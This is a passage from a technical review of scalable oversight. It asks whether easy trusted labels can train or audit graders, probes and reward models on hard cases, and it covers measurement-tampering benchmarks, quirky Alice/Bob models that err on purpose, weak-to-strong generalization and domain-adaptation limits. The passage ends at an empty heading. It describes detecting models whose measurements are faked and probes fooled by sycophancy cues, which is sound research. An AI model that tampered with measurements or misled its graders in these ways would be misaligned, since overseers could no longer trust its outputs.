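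Pikus and colleagues also tested one model on 15 much harder AIME questions. Training on easy problems left its score at 33.3%, and training on hard ones raised it to 40%, a difference of one question.

Problems can also be too hard to learn from. In *POPE* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model failed all 32 attempts at more than half of the problems in a mathematics set. Adding related easy problems did not solve this, because the model improved on the easy ones first and often stalled on the hard ones. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025) found that easy tasks helped early in training but led to overfitting unless the schedule phased them out. A developer with only easy trusted labels cannot follow such a schedule, because they have no hard tasks with trusted labels to replace the easy ones.

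*OMEGA* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the two lowest difficulty levels of many kinds of mathematics problem, then tested it on higher levels. The results varied widely by kind of problem. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the trained levels and by 53 at higher levels. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. For greatest common divisors, accuracy at level 3 rose from 6% to 10%, but at level 5 it stayed at 3%, even after training on levels 1 to 4.

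What makes the harder problems harder seems to matter. Some require more steps of a familiar method, some require combining several methods, and some require a method that never appears in the easy problems. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and found that training carried over to games with more numbers. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), models trained on chains of exactly three operations handled new chains of up to eight. In that paper, reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning on worked solutions by an average of 40 points.

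For problems that combine skills, training on the separate skills helped much less than training on combinations. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* reports that, with the same amount of reinforcement learning, accuracy on new combinations was 42.6% after training on chains of operations and 14.8% after training on single operations. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks preserved or improved the single skills, but training on single skills did not reliably improve performance on combined tasks. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that a model could learn to solve chains of three to five problems only if its earlier fine-tuning had included some chains of two.

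Results were better in programming. After training on basic simulations of moving objects, models in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) wrote fully correct programs for 60% to 70% of some new combinations of these, up from almost none. Their success rate stayed near zero on simulations with a qualitatively new kind of motion. *OMEGA* likewise found almost no gain on problems that needed an unfamiliar method. On one set of such problems, about matrix rank, training on the familiar method lowered accuracy by 30 points, from 70%.

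Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, could tell whether reinforcement learning taught small models new abilities or drew out existing ones, because they controlled all of the models' training data. Pretraining covered arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. They measured how often at least one of 128 attempts was right, which shows whether a model can solve a problem at all. On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning made single attempts more reliable but did not increase the number of problems the model could solve. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond that range, extended what it could solve, including problems with 15 to 20. Easy labels can therefore extend a model's ability if they are near the limit of what it can do, but labels well inside that limit mostly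 make it more consistent. *QuestA* (2025) found that training on easy problems lowered the share of problems a model could solve in repeated attempts.

*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports the most encouraging result for easy labels. Its method starts with easy labeled problems, which make up only 10% of the data, and then has the model train itself in rounds. It outperformed both supervised and unsupervised methods on three small models, with gains of 3.5% to 12.1%. Because the method includes self-training, these results do not isolate the effect of easy labels. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports a less favorable result. Among student models trained on a teacher's feedback, those that saw only very easy or only very hard problems generally did worse than those that saw a mixture.

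### Replacing weak labels and correcting them

These experiments support using easy gold labels alone when a model probably already has the needed knowledge and the hard cases are longer or more advanced versions of the easy ones. They give much less support when the hard cases need a new method. Most of the models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and a stronger model may succeed where these failed because it has more knowledge for easy examples to elicit. But Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that standard test sets make easy-to-hard methods look too good, partly because they seldom contain a feature that is more noticeable to a model than the truth.

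These experiments do not show that a correction of weak labels learned on easy cases works on hard ones. The models learn how inputs relate to true labels, p(y | x), but a correction relies on how inputs relate to the weak source's errors, P(E = 1 | x). The relationship to true labels can carry over from easy cases to hard ones even when the relationship to errors does not. Burns and colleagues draw a similar distinction, describing easy-to-hard generalization as a classic case of covariate shift and their main experiments as being more about noisy labels.

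Suppose a school trains a strong model on easy answers that teachers have verified. The model then marks 85% of hard answers correctly, compared with the weak grader's 70%. Easy-to-hard generalization has worked, and the school would benefit from using the model's marks for hard answers. But if the school used the same verified answers to estimate the weak grader's error rate, it would still get 5%, although the grader's error rate on hard answers is 30%.

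As with the second grader earlier, counting disagreements would not determine that rate without trusted labels on hard answers. The two sets of marks could disagree on between 15% and 45% of hard answers, depending on how many mistakes they share.

A strong model that can answer a hard question correctly can also spot a wrong weak label on it. In that case the model is replacing the weak label with its own answer, and the correction is only as good as that answer. A relabeling model or a matrix of noise rates has to capture where the particular weak grader goes wrong. A strong model may have learned a good deal of physics in pretraining, but it is unlikely to have learned the habits of one weak grader, so easy examples have much less to elicit.

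Hase and colleagues could calculate the gap recovered only because people had already answered the hard questions reliably. They caution that their results may not extend to questions for which almost no amount of human effort would produce reliable labels, such as unsolved scientific questions.

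## Graders and probes fitted on easy cases and used on hard ones

Hase et al. and Kordi et al. tested whether models trained on easy questions could answer hard ones. A developer can also use easy labels to train a grader, which judges another model's answers. The developer could then use the grader's judgments in hard cases, where trusted labels are missing.

### Why grading might carry over better than solving

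Much of the difficulty of solving a hard problem lies in finding the steps, and one bad step usually ruins the answer. A grader does not have to find the steps because it sees the finished solution, which it can check one step at a time. Hard solutions tend to be longer and depend on less obvious ideas, but many of their steps, such as expanding a bracket or substituting a value, also occur in easy solutions.

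A grader can also be useful without being accurate, as long as it ranks good solutions above bad ones. For example, a grader might accept 97% of sound steps and 20% of faulty ones, whatever the problem's difficulty, and pass a solution only if it accepts every step.

| Length of solution | Sound solutions passed | Solutions with one faulty step passed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | 89% | 18% |
| 12 steps | 69% | 14% |

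This grader still passes far more correct long solutions than incorrect ones, so it remains a good guide to which of two solutions is better. But it rejects 31% of correct long solutions, compared with 11% of correct short ones. An analyst therefore could not use its error rates on short solutions to estimate how many long solutions are correct.

The argument is weaker for mistakes that can't be located in a single step, such as a missing case in a proof, and for steps that use a method not found in the easy solutions. It hardly applies to questions of fact, where checking an answer is no easier than producing one.

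### Reward models trained on easier mathematics

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on the MATH competition problems, which come in five levels of difficulty. They used the questions, solutions and answers from levels 1 to 3, which they treated as easy, but only the questions from levels 4 and 5. They trained a solver and a reward model, a grader that gives solutions a numerical score, on the easy levels. Both started from Llemma, an open mathematical language model with 7 or 34 billion parameters.

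One kind of reward model learned whether whole solutions were right, and another learned from human labels on individual steps. A third, which learned from both, worked best with these human labels. To answer a test problem, the method has three steps:

1. The solver writes many solutions.
2. The reward model estimates the chance that each step is correct, and the product of these chances is the solution's score.
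3. The scores of all solutions with the same final answer are added up, and the answer with the highest total wins.

Majority voting, the usual alternative, gives every solution one vote. In an example that Sun and colleagues picked to illustrate the difference, a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometer and 90 seconds to travel the length of a hallway. The correct length is 10 meters, but the wrong answer, 36, got 139 votes and the right one got 99. Adding up the solutions' scores instead reversed the result, with 23.7 for the right answer and 11.3 for the wrong one.

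For the same number of solutions, weighted voting consistently beat majority voting, and its advantage was larger on the hard levels. Over all five levels, the 34-billion-parameter solver solved 46.0% of problems with a majority vote over 256 solutions and 52.5% with the reward model and 1,024 solutions, although some of that gain may come from the extra solutions. Even the 7-billion-parameter grader improved the larger solver's answers.

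The graders often misjudged single solutions. On test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong cases, the small combined grader judged 80% of steps and 74% of whole solutions correctly. Weighted voting can use such a weak signal because it adds up scores over hundreds of solutions. It cannot help when none of the solutions is right, which happened on many level 5 problems.

The method also worked on programming problems. A grader trained only on introductory problems chose among 16 programs for each interview-level question. Its choice was fully correct on 10.7% of the questions, compared with 6.0% for the solver's single best attempt. At least one of the 16 programs was correct on about 18% of the questions, and the grader chose a correct one in somewhat more than half of those cases.

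Using the grader to train the solver had much less effect on hard problems. With the human step labels, reinforcement learning against the grader's scores raised the small solver's accuracy from 28.2% to 45.4% on levels 1 to 3, but only from 12.2% to 14.9% (32 to 39 of 262 problems) on levels 4 and 5. With a different training set and algorithm, adding hard questions that only the grader could score lowered accuracy on the hard levels from 16.0% to 10.7%. Training pushes a solver toward whatever the grader scores highly, including flawed solutions, so it may require a better grader than choosing among finished solutions does.

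Sun and colleagues conclude that graders generalize from easy to hard problems better than solvers do. Their results more firmly support the weaker claim that a grader trained on easy problems is better than no grader. The comparison with majority voting does not measure how much a grader loses by not seeing hard problems. The solvers lost little from training on the easy levels alone, and the small solver did better that way, getting 12.2% of the hard problems right compared with 9.9% after training on all five levels.

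### Reading the answer from a model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing a text. The activations may contain information about the right answer even when the model's output is wrong. Researchers call extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge". People could train a probe on easy questions, where they can check that the model answers truthfully, and then use it on hard ones.

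Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this with language models fine-tuned to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when Bob appeared. In the addition task, for instance, a model given a Bob prompt accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. In the main experiment, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of each dataset with Alice in the prompt and tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob in the prompt.

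Mallen and colleagues report a version of the performance gap recovered, the measure that Burns and colleagues used. Its general form is

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Burns and colleagues use the weak teacher's accuracy as the floor and the accuracy of a student trained on correct labels as the ceiling. Mallen and colleagues use AUC, which here is the chance that a true statement scores higher than a false one. Their floor is the AUC of a probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers, and their ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained on correct labels with Alice in the prompt.

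The best kind of probe had an average AUC of 0.79, which recovered about 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. It recovered 89% when the test questions were not also harder than the training questions. Most of the information therefore carried over, but the share varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Floor | Ceiling | Gap recovered by the best kind of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
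| Whether a city is in the northern hemisphere | 0.53 | 0.87 | 92% |
| Whether a review is positive | 0.69 | 0.99 | 92% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.65 | 0.97 | 86% |
| Subtraction | 0.37 | 0.90 | 49% |
| Whether a city is a regional capital | 0.89 | 0.93 | −103% |

In the last row, the probe's AUC was only about 0.04 below the floor, but the result looks very bad because the gap there is so small. On science questions, the probe recovered 40% of the gap.

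Probes on the middle layers usually followed the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed what the model was about to output. The truth and the output are the same on Alice's questions, so the training labels can't show which one a probe follows. Mallen and colleagues tested probes on the kind of questions they were trained on and chose the earliest layer where the probe did nearly as well as at its best layer. This rule requires no labels on hard questions.

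They also tried contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs almost no labels. It looks for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones. Adding the unlabeled hard cases made the probe worse, although the ability to use them is the main attraction of such methods.

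The 75% figure may be optimistic for other models. The quirky models learned the correct answers alongside the wrong ones, so the correct answers were there for a probe to find. Most of the experiments also used fine-tuning that changes few parameters. When Mallen and colleagues updated every parameter, the best probe's recovery fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared.

### Trusted sets that contain no example of the failure

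A trusted set of easy cases may contain no examples of a failure that occurs only in hard cases, so a detector has to recognize that failure without having seen it. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets with this structure. Each case has several automatic measurements of whether some good outcome occurred. In the trusted set, the measurements always match the truth. In the larger and harder untrusted set, the measurements are sometimes all positive even though the outcome did not occur. The task is to tell these fake positives from real ones.

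In one of the datasets, the task is to judge whether short computer programs are correct, and the measurements are test results. The trusted programs have at most four lines, and the researchers removed every incorrect program of that length that passed some of its tests. Passing all the tests therefore guarantees that a trusted program is correct, but not that an untrusted one is.

Roger and colleagues give two reasons for leaving fake positives out of the trusted set. Labeling them would require another source of truth, such as human judgment, which might also be fooled. It may also be too hard to construct fake positives and still understand them well enough to label them correctly.

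Each detector's score is its AUC for telling real positives from fake ones, where guessing gives 0.5. On artificial code snippets, the simplest dataset, four techniques clearly beat plain training on the measurements, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of how close they came to a detector trained on true labels. On a dataset of generated stories, probes trained on the trusted set scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank fake positives above real ones. The best technique there, which looked for cases where the measurements disagreed with each other, was still far from perfect. On the program dataset, no technique beat the simple baselines.

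Mallen and colleagues had better results with a similar design. They recorded how probe scores at every layer were distributed on Alice's easy questions and flagged cases far from that pattern. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of 0.95. The name Bob, which never appeared in the easy set, may explain part of this result. But it cannot explain all of it, because one of the best versions scored only 0.75 to 0.90 on three datasets where the models treated Alice and Bob much alike.

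### Features that stand out more than the truth

Canavan and colleagues tested cases where another feature of a text is more prominent in a model's activations than its truth. They compared prompting, probes trained on easy labels, probes trained without labels, and combinations of these. The easy labels came from statements that one number is larger than another, and the hard tasks included word problems from GSM8K. Most tests used the base model Llama 3.1 8B, which had to judge each statement without writing out reasoning.

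Each GSM8K item paired a right solution with a wrong one, and the method had to pick the right one. In one version, the prompt included a professor's opinion of the answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. This sycophancy cue lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most accuracies by less than 5 points, and a change of verb tense changed them by less than 2.

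The professor was right exactly half the time, so a method that always followed the professor's opinion would be 50% accurate. A method that is normally right on 80% of items would fall to 70% if it followed the professor on a third of them. A loss of 10 points can thus mean that the professor's opinion decides a large minority of cases. Canavan and colleagues suggest that this opinion did more damage than punctuation or tense because it is more prominent to the model.

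They also used texts in which two features compete naturally. One dataset labels public statements for both factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt was about whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers followed political leaning. When it was about whether the statement was true, every method except one kind of ensemble still gave answers that matched political leaning better than accuracy. On news-site comments, most methods' answers matched toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt was about explicitness.

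Methods that learn from the unlabeled hard cases have another weakness, which is that their accuracy can depend on how many of those cases are true, and nobody knows that number. CCS and a related method did much worse when every GSM8K solution in the training set was correct than when the set was balanced. The researchers were surprised that the methods did about as well as on the balanced set, or better, when every solution was wrong. A probe trained only on easy labels avoids this problem because it does not use the hard cases in training.

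The mixed methods were meant to use the unlabeled hard cases to find which features matter there, and the easy labels to rule out irrelevant ones. One method trained a single probe on both sets together. Others combined up to 256 probes, giving more weight to those that did well on the easy labels. Similar ensembles were the exception on the political statements, but no method did well reliably.

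These conditions are harsher than Sun and colleagues' conditions. Comparing two numbers has little in common with checking a word problem, whereas level 3 and level 5 MATH problems share topics and techniques. Canavan and colleagues also left out methods that fine-tune the whole model, and they note that some of their datasets are unrealistic. The results show that easy labels alone do not steer a probe away from a prominent but irrelevant feature, though a larger and more relevant easy set might do better.

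### Confidence on questions without an answer

A good grader should give a middling score when a question has no correct answer, or none the model can find. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political value judgments, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership, and scored them with the larger Llama 3.1 70B. Correct solutions should score high, incorrect ones low, and political claims in between.

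They measured relative confidence as

½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (difference in means)²],

where G is the set of scores for GSM8K solutions and P the set for political claims. If the method scores both kinds of text in the same way, the result is 50%. If all the political claims get the average GSM8K score, it is 100%.

Every method without true labels stayed below 60%, including some that ranked right solutions above wrong ones with an AUC over 0.8. If the two means are equal, a value below 60% implies that the scores on political topics, such as gun laws, are at least 82% as spread out as the scores on mathematical ones.

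When the texts are as different as political claims and mathematics, relative confidence also partly reflects how easily a method can tell them apart. If a method gave every political claim the same score, two standard deviations below the average for mathematics, its relative confidence would be only 33%. CCS did something like this, separating the texts by the dataset they came from. In the running example, hard answers that teachers cannot check would look much more like the other answers, so this problem should be smaller, but the method might still score those answers confidently.

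### Weak supervisors that label unfamiliar data

So far, the easy labels have been correct. People or weak models may also learn a task on familiar cases and then label unfamiliar ones to train a stronger model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* studies this arrangement. In its first experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier trained on ordinary photographs. AlexNet labeled corrupted photographs, covering 19 kinds of corruption such as blur and noise, and a stronger model learned from those labels.

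The table shows some results for one version of the experiment. The performance gap recovered is calculated from accuracy using the formula above, and the student's accuracy can be worked out from the other columns.

| Photographs | Weak supervisor | Student trained on its labels | Student trained on correct labels | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 56.3% | 62.0% | 64.0% | 74% |
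| Changed color saturation | 45.7% | 51.9% | 59.7% | 44% |
| JPEG compression | 37.7% | 39.1% | 53.0% | 10% |
| Gaussian noise | 5.1% | 4.7% | 40.1% | −1% |
| Glass blur | 10.7% | 8.9% | 30.9% | −9% |

The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 corruptions when results from the two versions of the experiment are averaged, and on 6 and 14 when the versions are taken separately. Most of the shortfalls were small, so the more important finding is that the student usually gained almost nothing. If trained on correct labels, it could have recognized 40% of the noisy pictures, but it could learn little from a supervisor that was wrong 95% of the time.

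The paper's own method, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors and learns how much to trust each. If fᵢ(x) is supervisor i's prediction for input x, the training label is

θ₁f₁(x) + θ₂f₂(x) + … , with weights θ that add up to 1.

Training starts with equal weights and only the cases on which all supervisors agree. It then uses every case and alternates between improving the student and adjusting the weights so that the combined label better fits the student's predictions. This gives more weight to supervisors the student agrees with. In most runs, the most accurate supervisor got the largest weight, even though the method was never given the correct labels.

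On three image datasets with new camera locations, hospitals or time periods, RAVEN with three supervisors recovered 16% of the gap on average, compared with 10% for an equally weighted ensemble and 2% for a single supervisor. The paper describes the advantage over the equal ensemble as a 55% improvement, but average accuracy rose only from 49.7% to 51.5%, and correct labels would have given more than 80%. The share recovered was much higher on some text tasks, where the gap was small. For product reviews by new reviewers, Llama 3.1 8B recovered 75% of a four-percentage-point gap, compared with 11% under a single supervisor.

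RAVEN depends on the supervisors making different mistakes. Suppose three graders each mismark 30% of the hard answers in the running example. If their errors are independent, all three agree on 37% of the hard answers, and only 7% of those marks are wrong. If the same tangled arguments mislead all three, they agree on every answer, and 30% of the marks are wrong. No set of weights can correct a mistake that every supervisor makes. In the main experiments, the supervisors differed only in their random starting points, and the paper expresses doubt that this captures the variety among human experts.

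### Lost accuracy, a different concept and misplaced confidence

A grader that does worse on hard cases may still be measuring correctness, but with more noise. Its mistakes are then random, so combining many judgments helps. If three graders are each right on 70% of hard answers and err independently, their majority verdict is right on 78%. Sun and colleagues' reward models seem to have failed mostly in this way, since adding up many scores improved the results.

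Combining judgments does not help if the grader has learned a different concept that happened to match correctness on the easy cases. For example, a grader that had learned to recognize textbook methods would reject right answers that use an unfamiliar method and accept wrong ones that look conventional. Copies trained on the same easy answers would probably make the same mistakes, so their majority verdict would still be right only about 70% of the time. The probes that ranked fake positives above real ones, and those that followed political leaning instead of accuracy, fit this description better than they fit a simple loss of accuracy.

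Misplaced confidence is a separate problem, which AUC cannot detect because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A grader that gives every right answer a 99% chance of being right and every wrong answer a 98% chance has a perfect AUC, even though it rates the wrong answers as almost certainly right. Suppose the school in the running example accepts marks given with at least 90% confidence and sends the rest to teachers. If the grader's confidence on the 4,000 hard answers fell to 70%, in line with its accuracy, all of them would go to teachers. If it stayed at 95%, the school would accept all 4,000 marks, including the 1,200 wrong ones.

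## When some kinds of case are never verified

A grader trained on easy answers may work well on hard ones, but we cannot confirm this using a trusted set without hard answers. If all 500 verified answers in the running example are easy, about 25 will have wrong marks, so the estimated error rate will be about 5% instead of the true 15%. Reweighting cannot fix this because there are no verified hard answers to give more weight to.

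### Support and overlap

The support of a distribution is the set of cases that have a probability above zero. With p for the pool and q for the trusted set, as before, overlap means that the support of q contains the support of p:

q(x) > 0 wherever p(x) > 0.

Overlap requires P(S = 1 | x) to be above zero for every x that occurs in the pool. Many proofs need a stricter condition, that this probability never falls below some fixed positive number. Suppose one trusted answer in 10,000 is hard. Overlap can still hold, but a trusted set of 500 has a 95% chance of containing no hard answers, and if one did appear, it would get a weight of 4,000.

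Whether overlap holds also depends on what x records. The uncheckable hard answers described earlier had no chance of verification, but if x is only "easy" or "hard", the 50 checkable answers make overlap appear to hold. The trusted set can also miss cases because of their labels. If teachers verify hard answers only when they are right, the trusted set includes every difficulty level but no wrong hard answers.

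*Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) defines support over input-label pairs and distinguishes four ways a labeled sample's support can relate to its target's.

| Relation | In the running example | Does importance weighting work? |
|---|---|---|
| Same support | Teachers verify some easy and some hard answers | Yes |
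| Trusted set wider | They also verify practice answers, which the pool does not contain | Yes, with a weight of 0 for practice answers |
| Pool wider | They verify only easy answers | No |
| Each has cases the other lacks | They verify easy answers and practice answers | No |

We can prove that weighting fails in the last two rows by extending the importance-weighting identity. Let L be a loss that is always positive, such as cross-entropy.

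1. The weighted average of L over the trusted set is the sum of p(x, y) L(x, y) over the support of q, because each weight turns q into p.
2. The average over the pool is the same sum over the support of p. It has one part inside the support of q and one part outside.
3. The inside part equals the weighted average. The outside part is above zero, so the weighted average is too low, whatever the model.

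In the running example, each easy answer gets a weight of 0.6/1 = 0.6, so the weighted error rate is 0.6 × 5% = 3%. This omits the hard answers' contribution of 0.4 × 30% = 12%, which amounts to assuming that the grader never mismarks a hard answer. KLIEP and similar methods force the weights to average 1, which gives 5% and amounts to assuming that the grader mismarks hard answers as often as easy ones. The effective sample size does not reveal the problem. Because all the weights are equal, it is the full 500, twice as large as when the trusted set included hard answers.

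### Generalized importance weighting

Underestimating the loss does not always lead to a bad model. Fang and colleagues illustrate this with points in a two-by-two grid of squares. All 200 training points come from the two left squares, red on top and blue on the bottom. If the squares on the right have the same colors, a model trained on the left can extend its boundary straight across and classify every point correctly. If the colors on the right are reversed, as on a checkerboard, the training points look the same, but that boundary is correct only half the time.

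Their remedy is to split the target into the part that the training data cover and the part they do not. If α is the covered share, the average loss is

α · (weighted loss on the training data) + (1 − α) · (average loss on labeled cases from the uncovered part).

The weights here match the training data only to the covered part. In the running example, this gives 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15%, but the 30% has to come from verified hard answers.

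Fang and colleagues assume that a small labeled sample from the whole target is available. In one experiment, the task was to tell odd digits from even ones. The training pictures showed only the digits 0 to 3, while the small sample had two pictures of each of the ten digits. An algorithm that learns the outline of the training data then classified each picture in the small sample as inside or outside it. The method generally did better than dynamic importance weighting and other alternatives. It also succeeded on the checkerboard with one labeled point per square.

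A trusted set of only easy answers has no examples comparable to the 12 pictures of the digits 4 to 9. Even a few verified hard answers would help a good deal. If teachers could verify ten of them, chosen at random, the estimate for the pool would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

### The range that easy labels leave open

Without trusted labels for any hard answers, an analyst can still report a range for the grader's error rate. If h is the error rate on hard answers, the rate across the pool is 3% + 0.4 · h. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, called partial identification, starting in the late 1980s. The analyst reports every value that fits the data and the stated assumptions, then examines how each further assumption narrows the range.

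| Assumption about the hard answers | Error rate on hard answers | Error rate in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 3% to 43% |
| The grader does no better on them than on easy ones | 5% to 100% | 5% to 43% |
| It also does no worse than chance | 5% to 50% | 5% to 23% |

All three ranges contain the true rate of 15%. None of them would settle whether the grader meets a limit of 10%.

The assumption that the grader does no worse than chance narrows the range by 20 percentage points, but it can fail. Suppose 80% of the hard answers are wrong, and the grader passes 95% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones because it accepts confident arguments it cannot follow. It then mismarks 57% of the hard answers. The assumption that the grader does no better on hard answers could also fail, for instance if many students left the hard questions blank and the grader rejected every blank.

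Verifying more easy answers does not narrow the range. With 500 verified, each end of the 3% to 43% range has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. If teachers verified all 6,000 easy answers, they would know both ends exactly, but the range would still be 40 points wide because hard answers make up 40% of the pool. The range also assumes that the verified easy answers represent the other easy ones. Without that assumption, the teachers know only that 25 of 500 marks are wrong, and the error rate for the pool could be anywhere from 0.25% to 95.25%.

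*Resolution Is Not Accessibility* (Zhu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) calculates a similar limit for an audit of image classifiers that have to recognize clothing in ordinary pictures and in pictures rotated by 20 degrees. For each kind of picture, the log odds of an error may have shifted since an earlier calibration, and the auditor wants the average of the two shifts. The auditor assumes that the squares of the shifts add up to at most 0.5².

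If the auditor labels only ordinary pictures and the shift for those pictures is 0, the shift for rotated pictures could still be +0.5 or −0.5, making the average shift +0.25 or −0.25. The labels would look the same in both cases, so any estimate has an expected error of at least 0.25 in one of them, however many ordinary pictures the auditor labels. With 100 labels divided equally between the two kinds, the worst-case expected error was at most 0.237 for each of three classifiers. An auditor who needs a worst-case expected error of at most 0.24 could get it with 100 labels split this way, but not with any number of labels from ordinary pictures alone.

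The floor is as low as 0.25 only because the audit assumes a limit on the shifts. A similar assumption would mislead the school in the running example. If the school assumed that the odds of a wrong mark on a hard answer were within a factor of 1.65 (a difference of 0.5 in log odds) of the odds on an easy one, it would conclude that the error rate in the pool was between 4.2% and 6.2%. In fact, the odds on a hard answer are about eight times the odds on an easy one.

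### Impossibility results for domain adaptation

A cleverer algorithm might seem able to fill the gap by studying the unlabeled hard answers. Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning that tries this, using labeled cases from a source and unlabeled cases from a target. Its best-known guarantee says that a model's error on the target is at most the sum of three terms:

- its error on the source;
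- a measure of how far apart the source and target inputs are;
- λ, the lowest total error that any single model of the chosen type has on the source and the target together.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that assuming covariate shift cannot replace either of the last two terms. Even with covariate shift, if λ is small but the inputs may be far apart, or the inputs are close but λ may be large, then for any algorithm and any amount of data there is a target on which the algorithm has at least a 50% chance of getting at least half the cases wrong.

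The argument needs only two possible targets:

1. Choose source and target inputs that never coincide.
2. Give the target two possible labelings, each the opposite of the other. Covariate shift holds for both, because no input occurs in both sets and so none can have conflicting labels.
3. The algorithm receives the same data in either case, so it produces the same model. That model's error rates on the two labelings add up to 100%, which means that at least one of them is 50% or more.

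Two examples show how this affects reweighting. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and have the label 1, except between 0.7 and 0.9, where the label is 0. Target inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. The model predicts 1 below a cutoff and 0 above it. Unweighted training puts the cutoff at 0.7, which is wrong on only 10% of the source. Reweighted training uses only source cases above 0.9, so the model predicts 1 for every target input. This raises target accuracy from 0% to 100% if the target labels are 1, but lowers it from 100% to 0% if they are 0. The second case violates covariate shift because the same inputs have different labels in the source and target. Ben-David and colleagues restore covariate shift by letting source and target points alternate above 0.9 without coinciding. They add that giving the target points a tiny probability in the source would create overlap without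 changing the outcome.

These worst-case results show that successful adaptation depends on some assumption that connects the hard cases to the easy ones. They do not imply that adaptation usually fails. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, although most of that data can be unlabeled.

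### Smoothness

The simplest assumption connecting verified cases to unverified ones is that the error rate changes gradually. Suppose the school grades difficulty from 1 to 10, with 1,000 answers at each level, and teachers can verify only levels 1 to 6. The grader's error rate rises by one percentage point per level, from 2.5% at level 1 to 7.5% at level 6, and averages 5% across those levels. The table shows what follows if the rate changes by at most a fixed amount per level beyond level 6.

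| Largest change per level | Average error rate at levels 7 to 10 | Error rate in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5% to 10% | 5% to 7% |
| 2 points | 3% to 12.5% | 4% to 8% |
| 5 points | 1% to 20% | 3% to 11% |
| 9 points | 0% to 30% | 3% to 15% |

Assuming that the error rate changes smoothly from one level to the next can narrow the range a great deal, but the range includes the true rate only if the analyst allows changes nine times as fast as any seen among the easy answers. Easy labels can show how smoothly the error rate changes up to level 6, but they contain no evidence about level 7, where arguments might become too long for the grader to follow and its error rate might jump.

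Ben-David and colleagues give a more extreme counterexample than the checkerboard. Source and target points alternate along a line, with every source point labeled 0 and every target point labeled 1. The points can be arbitrarily close together, and the source labels look perfectly smooth because they never change. A model that fits the source is wrong on almost the whole target.

### A shared representation

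Another approach is to train a network to map easy and hard answers to features that have the same distribution in both groups. A classifier fitted to the features of the easy answers is then never applied in a region of feature space without trusted labels. This removes the distance term from the guarantee above, and the training requires no labels for the hard answers.

Matching the source and target features can increase λ, the lowest total error that a single classifier can reach on the two sets. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) show this with a small counterexample in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0 and have the label 1 if they are above −0.5. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2 and have the label 1 if they are below 1.5. A single rule, "label 1 between −0.5 and 1.5", is right on both. Now let the feature be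 x + 1 for source inputs and x − 1 for target inputs. Both sets of features are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so they match perfectly. But the label 1 now belongs to the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target. At each point, any classifier that uses this feature is wrong on exactly one of the two sets, so its error rates add up to 100% and reducing one increases the other.

Matched features also cause errors when the proportion of right answers differs between groups. Suppose 80% of easy answers and 30% of hard ones are right. If the features have the same distribution in both groups, a classifier must pass the same share of each group. Its error rates on the two groups then add up to at least 50%. For example, if it passes 80% of each group, it misjudges at least half of the hard answers. Zhao and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind.

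An analyst can check that the features match and that the classifier does well on easy answers. Both checks succeed in the counterexample, and measuring λ would require labels for hard answers. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) points to the underlying problem, which is that a transformation can discard information. In the counterexample, source input −0.9 and target input 1.1 get the same feature, although their labels differ. The paper also argues that matching the distributions is often stricter than necessary, and bases its own guarantee on how much of the target's support the source covers. A trusted set with only easy answers still leaves the hard ones uncovered.

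### Neighbors that connect hard cases to easy ones

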